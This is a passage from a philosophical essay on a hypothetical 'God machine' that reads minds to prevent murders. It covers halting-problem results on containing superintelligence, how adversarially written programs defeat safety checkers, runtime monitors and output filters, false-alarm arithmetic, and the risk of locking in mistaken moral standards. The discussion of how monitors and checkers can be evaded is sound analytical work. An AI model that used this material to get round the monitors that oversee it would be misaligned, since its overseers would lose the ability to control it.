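Englert and colleagues show that the robot's task remains impossible even if the engineer promises that her software always finishes quickly, which rules out endless loops. She could write software that responds to a signal *n* characters long by running the first *n* steps of some other computation, and misdirects a train only if the computation finishes within those steps. Each run is short, but there is no limit to how long a signal might be. Some signal would therefore misdirect a train exactly when the other computation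 eventually finishes, so the robot would again have to solve the halting problem. The robot could do its job if the signals had a maximum length, as they would in an actual signal box, though it might need a very long time.

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, uses Turing's result differently, arguing that a machine may never reach a moral verdict. In his example, a military drone is on its way to bomb an airbase when civilians gather beside the target. The drone must decide whether to abort, given its commitments to destroy military targets, limit collateral damage and obey international law. If its deliberation never ends, the strike goes ahead by default. Passamonti imagines a "Moral Checking Machine" that would establish beforehand whether the drone will decide, and argues that the halting problem makes certainty about this impossible. He concludes that a machine that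 learned its ethics from examples cannot be a moral agent, because a moral agent must be able to decide in every situation.

This does not follow, because Turing ruled out a checker that works for all programs, not one that works for a particular drone. The drone's designers could also have it abort if it had not decided within two seconds. It would then always act in time, though it might make the wrong choice. Passamonti assumes that a human operator would always reach a decision, which is doubtful. His example does show that the designers of a God machine would have to choose whether it allows or blocks an act when it runs out of time, and either could be a serious mistake.

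### What the proofs leave open

In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge object that engineers are interested in particular programs, not arbitrary ones. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no method can prove or refute every mathematical statement, and a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict. Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this objection and assumed that a superintelligence could run any program. CSER replies that designers need not build one that can.

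That reply does not directly help the God machine, because nobody designed human beings to be predictable. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a man with paper, pencil, rubber and enough discipline is in effect a universal machine, one that can carry out any program. Suppose Neil, the man with the inheritance, resolves to work through a program by hand and to shoot his uncle if it ever finishes. Must the God machine solve the halting problem to know whether he will shoot?

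It need not, because the proofs apply only to computations with no limit on their length, and Neil's lifespan limits how many steps he can complete. If he completed one step a second without sleeping for 80 years, he would get through about 2.5 billion steps. A computer that performed a billion steps a second could run that many steps of the same program in under three seconds and show whether he would finish it in his lifetime.

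The proofs also do not rule out the God machine for a more general reason. People will only ever make a finite number of decisions, and for any finite list of yes-or-no questions, a program that gives all the right answers exists, since it can be a table of those answers. Finding the answers may be hopeless, but the obstacle would then be ignorance rather than uncomputability.

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrated how hard such questions are with the busy beaver, a competition to find the program of a given size that runs longest, or writes most, before stopping. In 2021 mathematicians had not settled the case of Turing machines, very simple imaginary computers, with five internal states. *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) reports that an online collaboration settled it in July 2024 after two years of work. According to *Determination of the fifth Busy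 Beaver value* (2025), the collaboration determined whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts, and the longest-running machine that halts takes 47,176,870 steps. By 2010 Pavel Kropitz had found a six-state machine that runs for more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps before halting.

A time limit or a finite memory makes questions about harm answerable in principle, but perhaps not in practice. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) considers a system that always finishes and accepts inputs of *L* bits. One could check it completely by trying all 2ᴸ inputs. For 300-bit inputs, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ trials, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

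Pérez-Acle proves that to be right about whether any program will perform a forbidden act within a time limit, a checker must sometimes take about as long as the limit itself. Suppose the limit is *T* steps. Someone can write a program that runs the checker on the program's own text and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker finishes with enough steps left for the program to act, the prediction is wrong. Pérez-Acle tested eight checkers, each against a program written to defeat it, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The one that simulated the program for the full time was always right, and the other seven were always wrong.

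Programs that nobody has written to defeat a checker are much easier to check. Pérez-Acle also generated 2.2 million random programs, of which about 1.6 per cent were unsafe. Among the longest unsafe programs, a test of 8 steps missed 30 per cent, but a test of 128 steps missed none that he could classify. These figures depend on how he generated the programs, and Englert and colleagues warn that it is hard to define a "typical" program when there are infinitely many. For the same reason, it is unclear what Alfonseca and colleagues mean when they concede that a detector could have an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". An error rate depends on which cases the detector is given and how often, and their proof specifies neither.

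The God machine has another advantage over these checkers, which must approve or reject a program before it runs, in that it can watch the program run. Given *HaltHarm*, it could let the computation run indefinitely and step in only if the program reached the harmful instruction, so it would never need to determine whether the computation would finish. Pérez-Acle presents runtime monitors, which intercept a forbidden operation when a program attempts it, as a way around his own theorem.

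Melo and colleagues describe a similar filter. After a system produces an output, a judge program checks it and, if it fails, substitutes one that has already passed. The God machine similarly replaces a murderous intention with a harmless one. The filter works only if an acceptable substitute is always available. Neil usually has one, because he can go home, but a surgeon in the middle of an operation cannot safely stop, and a person who is neglecting a duty has to do what that duty requires.

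Watching also fails when the harm comes long after the act. Génova, Moreno and González (2023), in *Machine Ethics*, point out that if only immediate effects counted, a killer robot could escape blame by arranging for its victim to die a week later. Someone who posts a poisoned cake has finished acting days before anyone eats it, so a machine that watches only for the moment of harm may be too late to change the sender's mind. The machine has to predict that the cake will poison someone, or at least recognise the sender's intention.

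A detector can also avoid missing any harm by blocking whatever it cannot prove safe. The programs that Blanchard and colleagues used had three possible answers (halts, does not halt and unknown), and a cautious detector would treat "unknown" as dangerous. The Linux operating system already has a verifier that admits an extension only if it can prove the extension safe, and it rejects some harmless ones. Pérez-Acle proves that every checker of this kind must reject infinitely many safe programs if there is no time limit. Alfonseca and colleagues ruled out only detectors that never miss a harm and never raise a false alarm, so their result does not rule out a cautious detector. Whether people could tolerate such a God machine depends on how many harmless acts it would block.

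### Effects that nobody can trace

The proofs assume that harm is a recognisable event, such as an instruction in a program. With real acts, it may be unclear which later events count as harm and how far ahead the machine has to predict.

The philosopher James Lenman argued in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) that people know almost nothing about the total consequences of what they do. He imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who has killed everyone in a village except a pregnant woman, whom he spares out of compassion. She turns out to be a distant ancestor of Hitler. Ordinary acts can have effects on this scale too, because they change who is born. If a driver lets someone cross the road, both get home at slightly different times, and a couple who conceive a few minutes later than they otherwise would will almost certainly have a different child. That child's descendants may include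 a tyrant or a great doctor. Lenman used this against consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences. If the view were true, he argued, people would have no idea which acts were right.

Hilary Greaves replied in *Cluelessness* (2016) that in many such cases the unknown effects give nobody a reason to act one way or the other. The driver has no more reason to think that stopping will produce a tyrant than that driving on will, so she can go by the effects she can foresee, such as the pedestrian's safety. Greaves thought the problem was much harder when there are specific reasons to expect large long-run effects in both directions. Giving money to save children's lives, for instance, may also affect the size of the future population, for better or worse.

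Her reply is convincing about what the driver ought to do, but it supports a guarantee only if wrongness depends on evidence. If wrongness depends on all the actual consequences, the guarantee machine would have to trace the effects of letting someone cross the road through every later generation. Having better evidence than the driver might make its task harder, because that evidence might be enough to upset the balance but not enough to show which choice was better. If the machine did trace all the effects, it might have to make the bandit kill the woman because her death would have better consequences.

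This problem mostly does not affect the God machine. Murder is wrong because of what it does to the victim, whatever the victim's descendants might have done. Only a strict consequentialist would say that preventing a murder was wrong because a descendant of the victim became a tyrant centuries later, and even a consequentialist could not have known that at the time.

### Predicting a world that the machine changes

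Génova and colleagues add that a robot has difficulty predicting the future partly because its own actions will affect what happens. The God machine would face this problem on a vast scale. If it predicts that Neil will shoot his uncle and then stops him, its prediction turns out false. The machine can easily avoid this error by predicting what Neil would do if it left him alone.

But even that prediction can depend on what the machine does later. Suppose it is deciding whether to let Neil drive home in a rage. He might try to run someone over, but letting him go is safe if the machine will stop him then. To know whether it will, the machine has to predict its own later decision, which may depend on its predictions about even later events. It cannot do this by simulating itself in full, because the simulation would have to contain a simulation of itself, and so on without end.

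The machine may not need so much detail. Someone who installs a thermostat can predict that the room will stay at about 20 degrees without knowing when the heating will come on. Likewise, the machine could rely on its own policy of stopping murders without working out each future intervention. Relying on the policy is reasonable if the policy works, but it cannot be part of the proof that the policy works.

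People can also react to the predictions. If the machine announced that Neil would go home by the motorway, he might take another road out of spite, just as Pérez-Acle's program does the opposite of what the checker predicts. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that announced predictions can still come true, with an argument that also applies to traffic. Suppose that when the machine announces that a share *x* of drivers will use the motorway, a share *f*(*x*) does. If *f* is continuous, meaning that small changes in the announcement never make the response jump, then *f*(*x*) = *x* for at least one value of *x*, and announcing that value makes it true. There may be no such value for Neil alone, because he either takes the motorway or doesn't, and he is determined to do the opposite of whatever he hears.

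Keeping predictions secret would solve this for most people, and the God machine works in secret. But a group might build a copy of the machine, connect it to a tank of poison gas, and set it to release the gas if it predicted that the tank would stay sealed. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must have more memory than the programs it judges, apart from a fixed allowance. A human brain could not hold a copy of a machine that monitors all human brains, but another computer might. The God machine could not reliably predict what that computer would do, though it could stop the group from building the computer or keep the tank's valve shut.

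Even successful interventions have side effects. When the machine makes Neil forget his plan and go home, he meets different people and his uncle goes on living, which changes later events in the ways that Lenman described. The God machine would not need to control these effects, because it has to control only the number of grave wrongs. If wrongness depended on all the actual consequences, the guarantee machine would have to foresee these side effects too, along with the side effects of any further interventions it made because of them.

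## How low the error rates would have to be

The proofs about computation don't rule out a God machine that rarely makes mistakes. But because murder is also rare, the machine's error rate would have to be extremely low. If it wrongly stopped even one harmless decision in a million, nearly everyone it stopped would be innocent.

### One killing in 71 million decisions

The calculation needs a few definitions. The base rate, *b*, is the share of all decisions that would end in a grave wrong. The sensitivity, *s*, is the share of those decisions that the machine detects, so it misses 1 − *s* of them. The false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of all other decisions that it stops by mistake. Bayes' theorem then gives *v*, the share of the machine's alarms that are correct:

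*v* = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Here *sb* is the share of all decisions that set off a correct alarm, and *f*(1 − *b*) is the share that set off a false one.

Suppose the machine stops only killings. Arab News' *Five women killed each hour by relatives in 2025* (2026) reports United Nations estimates that 78,000 women and girls were victims of intentional homicide in 2025 and that women made up 19 per cent of all victims, which implies about 410,000 victims in total. The 2024 figures in the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) and UN Women's *Femicides in 2024* (2025) and UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026) imply about 415,000. UNODC estimated 458,000 for 2021.

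These numbers only approximate what the machine would look for. As UNODC's *Intentional Homicide* (2026) explains, the agency counts victims, so a gunman who kills five people adds five to the total. It also includes killings by people who intended only serious injury, and it estimates figures for countries that supply none. But these problems are small compared with the difficulty of estimating how many decisions people make.

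If 8 billion people each make ten morally relevant decisions a day, they make 2.92 × 10¹³ a year, or about 926,000 a second. One in 71 million of these decisions ends in a killing. The figure of ten is an assumption, since nobody has a way of counting such decisions.

Now suppose the machine misses no killings and raises one false alarm per million harmless decisions. In every 71 million decisions, it stops one killer and 71 innocent people, so about 1.4 per cent of its alarms are correct. Over a year it prevents 410,000 killings and wrongly changes people's minds 29 million times. For 99 per cent of its alarms to be correct, it could raise only about 4,100 false alarms a year, or 1.4 per 10 billion decisions.

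Changing the stipulated ten changes these rates in proportion:

| Decisions per person per day | False alarms a year, at one per million | Share of alarms that are correct | False-alarm rate needed for 99% to be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 million | 12% | 1.4 in 1 billion |
| 10 | 29 million | 1.4% | 1.4 in 10 billion |
| 100 | 292 million | 0.14% | 1.4 in 100 billion |

The limit of 4,100 false alarms a year is the same in every row because it depends only on the number of killings, not the number of decisions. To stay within it, the machine could wrongly change an average person's mind only once in nearly two million years of monitoring. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the most frequently quoted requirement for airliners as less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. A God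 machine that made one false alarm per billion person-hours of monitoring would make about 70,000 a year, 17 times the limit.

The calculation overstates the difficulty in one respect, because most decisions are easy to judge. Nobody who could read a woman's thoughts while she chose a birthday card would take her for a murderer. If the machine correctly clears all but one decision in 100,000, 292 million hard cases remain each year, including the 410,000 killings. The rest involve surgeons, people defending themselves, people who fantasise about murder, and men like Neil on the nights when they sit outside the house and then drive home. To stay within 4,100 false alarms, the machine could be wrong about only one in 70,000 of these harmless cases. That is much less demanding than 1.4 in 10 billion, though these are the cases in which context and timing are hardest to judge.

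The share of correct alarms also depends on where people live. The UN Statistics Division reports 19.3 homicide victims per 100,000 people in Latin America and the Caribbean in 2024, and 0.9 in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia. If each person made ten decisions a day and the machine raised one false alarm per million decisions, about one alarm in 20 would be correct in the first region and one in 400 in the second, even though the machine would be equally accurate in both.

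The rarer grave wrongs are, the more accurate the machine would have to be to justify stopping anyone. This is a problem for the story of 2045, in which moral enhancement has made such wrongs very rare and the machine is a backup. If enhancement cut killings to a hundredth of their present number, the machine would still raise 29 million false alarms a year, and only one alarm in about 7,000 would be correct.

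More of the God machine's alarms would be correct if it also looked for rape, torture and serious assault, which are much more common than killings. If all these grave wrongs were together 100 times as common, 58 per cent of its alarms would be correct at one false alarm per million. The share would be higher for the guarantee machine, since people often lie and break promises. If one decision in a thousand were a moral mistake, 99.9 per cent of its alarms would be correct. But there would be 29 billion mistakes a year to prevent, and a machine that caught 99.9 per cent of them would miss 29 million. Misses would therefore be a bigger problem for the guarantee machine than false alarms, which are the God machine's main difficulty because murder is rare.

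### How errors combine

To prevent a killing, the machine would have to read a mind, know the circumstances, foresee the outcome, judge the act and intervene. Suppose each step succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time, and failure at one step doesn't change the chance of failure at another. All five steps would then succeed 99.5 per cent of the time (0.999⁵), and about 2,000 killings a year would get through. If the failures tended to happen in the same cases, the overall success rate would be higher, but never above 99.9 per cent.

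False alarms can behave in the opposite way, because designers can add a second check. Suppose two detectors each wrongly flag one harmless decision in 100,000, and the machine acts only when both flag the same decision. If their errors are independent, both will wrongly flag only one harmless decision in 10 billion. That rate would be low enough for 99 per cent of alarms to be correct, provided that requiring both flags did not cause too many misses.

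The errors probably wouldn't be independent. Engineers have tried a similar approach with software, asking separate teams to write versions of the same program in the hope that they would make different mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini report that this improves reliability, but much less than it would if the errors were independent. The teams make similar errors, and some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too.

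A surgeon's decision to cut into a patient would be hard for any stabbing detector to classify. Suppose that one decision in a thousand is hard, and that each detector wrongly suspects 1 per cent of the hard ones and none of the others. Each is still wrong once in 100,000 decisions overall. But even if their errors are independent among the hard cases, both will be wrong about the same decision once in 10 million, 1,000 times as often as in the simple calculation. The machine would wrongly change people's minds 2.9 million times a year instead of 2,900.

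### Three centuries without a miss

A machine might be reliable enough even if no one could show that it was. Suppose the designers will accept one missed killing a century. At 410,000 killings a year, that is a miss rate of 2.4 in 100 million, which means a 99 per cent chance of no misses in any given year.

If the machine detects *n* killings without a miss, one can say with 95 per cent confidence that its miss rate is below 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It works because a machine that misses a share *m* of killings has a (1 − *m*)ⁿ chance of detecting *n* in a row, which is close to *e*^(−*mn*) when *m* is small and falls to 5 per cent when *mn* is about 3. To show that the rate is below 2.4 in 100 million, the machine would have to detect about 123 million killings in a row, which is 300 years of the world's total.

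Claims weaker than a near-guarantee are much easier to test. Detecting 3,000 killings in a row would show that the machine missed fewer than one in a thousand, and that many happen worldwide in under three days. No finite test could show that the machine would never miss one.

Engineers reached a similar conclusion about aircraft and nuclear power stations in the 1990s. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that should fail in only one of a billion ten-hour missions. A tester running a single copy would have to wait about 1.14 million years, on average, to observe one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would still be 114 years.

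Finding and repairing faults does not avoid the problem. Butler and Finelli took data from a program that failed on 98 per cent of inputs after the first repair and on fewer than one in a thousand after the sixth. Extending the trend, they estimated that the program would need 23 repairs to meet their target for ultra-reliability, and that finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Early repairs bring large gains because testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first. Littlewood and Strigini mention some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

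They also calculated what an observer should conclude if she begins with no opinion about a program and sees it run for *t*₀ hours without failing. On their assumptions, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

The chance is one half when *t* = *t*₀, so she can give even odds on a billion more hours without failure only if she has already seen a billion. She can be more confident only if she has other reasons to trust the program, such as the success of earlier products built in the same way. But even if ten earlier projects had all met such a standard, and she knew nothing else, Littlewood and Strigini's formula would give the next project an 11 in 12 chance of doing so. The first God machine would have no earlier God machines to compare it with.

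A test result also applies only to the program tested and the conditions of the test. Each repair can introduce a new fault, and the God machine of the 2012 story teaches itself, so after a century of testing it might be a very different program. The conditions would change too, because people who knew the machine stopped murders might plan them differently or stop planning them.

Instead of testing a program, programmers can sometimes prove mathematically that it meets its specification, as with the verifier that protects the Linux operating system. Littlewood and Strigini point out that such a proof is about a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match reality. They thought proofs might eventually give nearly complete assurance for small, well-understood problems. But nobody has a formal description of murder that correctly handles the mother defending her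 child and the amateur with a knife at the roadside, so a program could meet a flawed description perfectly and still stop the wrong people.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that their basic message from about 20 years earlier still held. A proposed British nuclear reactor required a protection system that would fail no more than once in a billion demands, 100 times as strict as the requirement for the Sizewell B power station two decades before. They deny having set a fixed limit on what engineers can show, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence. A program that interprets every human brain could not be as simple as some nuclear protection systems, which could in principle consist of a few lines of code.

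### The killing that did not happen

Engineers testing a God machine would also need a reliable way to check its answers. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that faster computers had made very extensive testing feasible, but that this shifted the doubt to the test oracle, the means of judging whether each answer is right. Butler and Finelli had also pointed out that checking answers can take longer than producing them. An oracle for the God machine would have to determine whether a man whose mind the machine had changed would otherwise have killed someone. The machine was built to answer that question, and if engineers already had a reliable way to answer it, they could have used it in the machine.

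Before switching on the interventions, the designers could run a trial in which the machine only made predictions. They could easily count the false alarms, which would be the predicted killings that did not happen. By the rule of three, 21 billion harmless decisions without a false alarm would show that the false-alarm rate was below 1.4 in 10 billion, and people worldwide make that many harmless decisions in a little over six hours. A fair test would take longer, since those six hours might include little war or weekend drinking. Even in six hours, nearly 300 people would die in killings that the machine was supposed to predict, and the operators would have to let them happen.

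Once the machine started to intervene, missed murders would be easier to detect than false alarms, because a murder usually leaves a body. After a false alarm, the man goes home and remembers nothing, which is also what happens after a correct intervention. In Neil's case, his uncle would be alive the next morning whether or not Neil would have killed him without the machine.

There would still be some evidence about the machine's overall accuracy. If killings fell from 410,000 a year to none and the machine recorded 29.6 million interventions, people could infer that roughly one in 72 had been necessary, though not which ones. This estimate would be unreliable, since knowing about the machine might have deterred some people from murder, while others might have formed the same intention several times in an evening, triggering it each time.

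The only direct way to check the alarms is to leave some of them unanswered. To show with 95 per cent confidence that at least 99 per cent of alarms were correct, the operators could pick about 300 at random and do nothing. If all 300 ended in a killing, the machine would have passed the test, but 300 people whom it could have saved would be dead. If one of the 300 alarms did not end in a killing, the operators would need to leave still more unanswered to support the same claim.

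Waiting until the last moment would reduce this problem. If the machine stopped Neil only when he had aimed at his sleeping uncle and begun to squeeze the trigger, a camera could record good evidence that the alarm was correct. But Neil would then notice the intervention, and the designers would still lack such evidence about someone who was neglecting a duty or posting a poisoned cake.

### Forecasting real violence

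Psychiatrists and prison services already use records and interviews to try to predict who will be violent. *Ethical and legal considerations of artificial intelligence applications*, a plan for a review of the field, lists the factors typically included in their assessment tools. Some change slowly or not at all, such as being male, having first offended young and a history of substance use. Others can change within days, including psychiatric symptoms, mood and whether the person is taking treatment. The plan also notes growing recognition that these tools have limited accuracy.

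In 2012 Seena Fazel and colleagues published a review of tools for predicting violence that covered 73 samples and 24,827 people. *A Critical Review of Research Methods* (Pistone, 2012) examined the review's methods and argued that psychologists would predict violence better if they also considered personality traits. Even a review of this size is too small to test a God machine. Suppose that all 24,827 people had been harmless and that a tool had cleared every one. By the rule of three, this would show only that the tool wrongly flagged fewer than about one harmless person in 8,000. Research on this scale can help a hospital decide whom to supervise, but it cannot measure error rates of one in a million, let alone one in several billion.

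Researchers have also mostly tested the tools on offenders and psychiatric patients with a history of violence. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) reviews studies of people discharged from secure hospitals. Staff in these hospitals use such tools routinely, but the extent and quality of the evidence were still uncertain, which prompted the review.

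Results from these groups would not carry over to the whole population. If a tool flags 90 per cent of the people who will be violent and 10 per cent of those who will not, then among 1,000 patients, 200 of whom will be violent, it flags 180 correctly and 80 wrongly. That makes 69 per cent of its warnings right. If a government used an equally accurate tool on all 8 billion people to find next year's killers, it would flag about 370,000 of them along with 800 million people who would kill nobody, so about one warning in 2,200 would be right.

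The same thing happens with the known warning signs of domestic killings. UNODC and UN Women list previous violence, threats, and an actual or pending separation. They also report that about one in four women aged 15 to 49 has ever experienced physical or sexual violence from a husband or male partner. That is hundreds of millions of women. Partners and other relatives killed nearly 50,000 women and girls in 2024, so for each victim there are thousands of women who have experienced such violence. Previous violence is a good reason to offer a woman protection, but very weak evidence that a particular man is about to kill.

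In 2025 British newspapers reported that the Ministry of Justice had been studying whether official records could help identify people likely to kill. The ministry described the project as research. Even if such a project succeeded, most of the people it identified as being at higher risk would never kill anyone, because killing is very rare.

A machine that read a person's present intentions would have much better information than a criminal record provides, so the weakness of today's tools does not show that it would fail. Fried's recordings from inside patients' brains are a closer comparison, but their accuracy of a little over 80 per cent is far from one false alarm in 7 billion decisions, even allowing for great progress.

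### How much error to accept

Defenders of the machine can reply that 99 per cent is an arbitrary target, because the number of false alarms people should tolerate depends on the stakes. The machine with one false alarm per million saves a life for every 71 innocent people whose minds it changes. If each of the 71 loses only a passing thought, many people would accept the exchange, and so would Persson and Savulescu if they weighed harms as described above.

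The reply is good, and engineers reason similarly. Littlewood and Strigini observed that human surgery fails fairly often, so a moderately dependable robot would often reduce the risk to patients. By the same reasoning, the God machine would only have to improve on a world with 410,000 killings a year.

But the argument needs an estimate of how much harm false alarms would do, and some would do more than erase a passing thought. If one in a thousand led to a death, because the machine had stopped a surgeon or someone fighting off an attacker, about 29,000 people would die each year for the 410,000 it saved. If one in 71 did, the machine would cause as many deaths as it prevented. Such cases would probably make up a disproportionate share of the false alarms, since these acts most resemble murder. Nobody could tell false alarms from correct ones, so it would be hard to find out which of these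 estimates was right.

The stakes are highest in Persson and Savulescu's original case. Suppose someone tries to release an engineered virus once every ten years, and each release would kill 20 million people. A machine that stopped 99.5 per cent of the attempts would fail about once in 2,000 years. It would reduce average deaths from two million a year to 10,000, and people might accept many false alarms for that. But anyone who defends the machine this way has given up the guarantee demanded in 2008 and is arguing for a large reduction in risk.

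They would also have to accept it with very little evidence. To show that the machine missed fewer than one attempt in a thousand, its operators would need to observe 3,000 attempts over 30,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini thought that where engineers cannot demonstrate the required reliability, society may still set a less stringent requirement, as long as it treats this as a social and political decision about acceptable risk and does not overstate the technical evidence. People frightened enough of the virus might reasonably decide to switch the machine on, even with little evidence for its 99.5 per cent figure.

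## Which moral standard the machine would apply and who could correct it

A God machine that always followed its designers' moral standard would still do wrong wherever that standard was mistaken. People have often been confident in moral views that later generations found appalling.

### A machine built in 1850

Slave-owners in Kentucky, had they built a God machine in 1850, could have given it the rule from the 2012 story, which is to block any act that would have sent someone to prison. Congress that year made hiding a fugitive slave punishable by up to six months in prison, and slave states treated helping one escape as a form of theft. If a farmer's wife found a runaway in her barn and was about to hide him, the machine would class her act as theft and change her mind, even with all the facts about both of them, including what his owner would do to him if he went back. Better sensors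 would make no difference, because the result comes from the rule and not from missing information.

Fortunately, the actual law was much less effective. Many people broke it, and some juries refused to convict them. Their disobedience helped the fugitives and made other people ask whether the law was right. The machine would have prevented that disobedience and so removed one of the ways people discovered the mistake.

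Savulescu and Persson could reply that the Kentucky machine has the wrong rule. In their article, whether the machine intervenes also depends on how badly an act would harm a sentient being's interests. A machine using that standard would have stopped the whippings and left the farmer's wife alone. But the slave-owners would not have installed that standard, and they thought their moral views were free of such mistakes. The reply helps only if today's designers are not making similar mistakes.

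Scattered mistakes, like those of juries, are also easier to discover. If each of 1,000 juries independently has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging a certain kind of case, about 100 will get it wrong, and people can compare their verdicts with the other 900. If one machine instead judges all 1,000 cases by a standard that has a 10 per cent chance of being mistaken about them, the expected number of errors is still 100, but the machine will make either none or 1,000. If it makes 1,000, there will be no correct verdicts to compare them with. A second machine applying the same standard would not help.

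Herzog (2021), in *Three Risks That Caution Against a Premature Implementation of Artificial Moral Agents*, describes a similar case on a smaller scale, in which a chief executive buys software that copies her moral views and uses it to manage parts of her company. Human managers sometimes resist her orders because they have aims of their own, such as protecting the environment, but the software never would.

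### Wrongs that nobody has noticed yet

People now may be in no better position than the slave-owners. Williams (2015) argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* that modern Western societies are probably committing some grave wrong on a large scale without knowing it.

One of Williams's arguments is inductive. Nearly every society in history has practised something monstrous, and many of the people who took part sincerely thought they were doing right. The Romans kept slaves and crucified people, yet were proud of having abolished human sacrifice. Williams notes that his parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the generation after theirs were the first to get everything right.

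His other argument is that a society can go wrong in many ways. Americans slaughter about 100 million pigs a year. If a pig is a hundredth as conscious as a human, and the wrongness of killing is proportional to consciousness, that is as bad as killing a million people. If human fetuses have the same right to life as adults, abortion has been a catastrophe of similar size. If neither pigs nor fetuses matter, perhaps society wrongs the million or so women a year who become pregnant by accident and give up their plans because they have learned that they should. A society could also be badly wrong about prisons, world poverty or its duties to future generations.

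If someone is 95 per cent sure of being right on each of 15 such questions, and the questions are independent, the chance of being right on all of them is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46 per cent. This figure depends on the assumption of independence. Some mistakes exclude each other, since a society cannot punish the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently. If all 15 excluded each other, the chance would fall to 25 per cent. But mistakes may also occur together, because people who reason badly about one question reason badly about others. In the extreme case, the chance would rise to 95 per cent. Williams considers his figures conservative, since a full list of possible catastrophes would be much longer. The inductive argument does not depend on these figures.

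A guarantee machine with today's moral standard would repeat all of today's moral mistakes, so on these figures it would more likely than not allow some catastrophe to continue. The God machine has less to get right because it blocks only what nearly everyone condemns. It would allow most of Williams's examples, as the law does now. Even so, a mistake about what to permit can lead to a mistake about what to block. If farming pigs is a catastrophe, people who break into farms to free pigs resemble the people who hid fugitives, and a machine that prevented every crime punishable by prison would stop these rescuers.

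Williams thinks societies should treat moral inquiry as an urgent priority and keep enough flexibility and spare resources to change their policies quickly when they discover a mistake. He writes for readers who believe there are moral facts, but most other accounts of moral mistakes also allow that a whole society can make one.

### Whether morality fits into rules

Moral particularists believe that no finite set of rules would be right, so in their view the designers could not avoid these mistakes by thinking harder about the machine's rules.

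The philosopher Jonathan Dancy argues that the same fact can count in favour of an act in one case and against it, or not at all, in another. Borrowing a book from a man normally gives the borrower a reason to return it to him. If she discovers that he stole it from a library, Dancy says, she may have no reason to return it to him. A program that gave each feature of an act a fixed weight and added up the weights would therefore make mistakes, because a feature's weight, and even whether it counts for or against the act, depends on the other features.

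John McDowell argued in *Virtue and Reason* (1979) that however carefully someone wrote down her moral outlook as a code, applying it mechanically would strike her as wrong in some cases. She could add an exception each time, but she would see the need for it by using judgement that the code did not contain. McDowell drew on Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who has learned to add 2 repeatedly but continues after 1,000 with 1,004 and 1,008, believing he is doing the same as before. Giving him another rule doesn't help if he can misread that too.

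Particularism is a weaker objection to the God machine than to the guarantee machine. Dancy himself allowed that some facts may always count against an act, such as that it causes gratuitous pain to an unwilling victim, and the worst acts on the God machine's list involve facts of that kind.

Another reply is that a machine can learn from examples without explicit rules. Programs recognise faces although nobody can write down what distinguishes one face from another. Such a program still carries out a fixed series of calculations, but that is compatible with particularism, which denies only that people can put morality into a code of principles. Particularists don't deny that a finite physical system can judge well, since human beings are such systems.

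McDowell raised a deeper objection in 1981, when he suggested that the acts people call kind might have nothing in common that an outsider who did not share their concerns could recognise. If so, a machine that had only descriptions of movements, injuries and words would find no pattern to extend to new cases. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied in 2000 that people learn moral words from a limited number of examples and then mostly agree about new cases, which would be inexplicable if there were no pattern to learn. Their reply is persuasive, but it implies only that a machine could learn how the people around it use the word "wrong". In Kentucky in 1850, many people would have said it was wrong to hide someone who had escaped slavery, so a machine that learned the word from them could have repeated their mistake.

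### What the machine could learn from

Laws, court judgments, surveys and books record what people have thought about right and wrong. In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) complains that engineers often treat ethics as whatever most people believe, although the history of slavery shows that both the majority and the law can be mistaken. He adds that there is no body of ethical truths on which to train a machine.

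In *The Immoral Machine* (2019), Harris attacks a study in which Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people around the world whom a driverless car should spare if it could not avoid killing someone. He objects to treating the public's preferences as permission to build cars that choose whom to kill on that basis. His objection applies with more force to a God machine, because nobody could act against the preferences it had learned.

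Checking what the machine had learned would be as hard as choosing the examples. Comparing its verdicts with human judgement is a good test as long as the examiners judge better than the machine. If it disagrees with them about pigs, for example, they cannot tell from the comparison whether the mistake is the machine's or their own. In *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) discuss a similar "bootstrapping problem" in moral enhancement. A person whose moral capacities have changed has to use those same capacities to judge whether the change was an improvement. They point out that people who try to improve themselves by ordinary means have the same problem.

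Designers could test a machine by training it only on writings from before 1800 and checking whether it condemned slavery. A pass would be encouraging but inconclusive, because Quakers and others had condemned slavery by then, and the machine might have picked up a minority view that happened to prevail later. The examiners would also be judging its answers by the views of their own time, which may contain the same kind of mistakes they hoped the machine would find.

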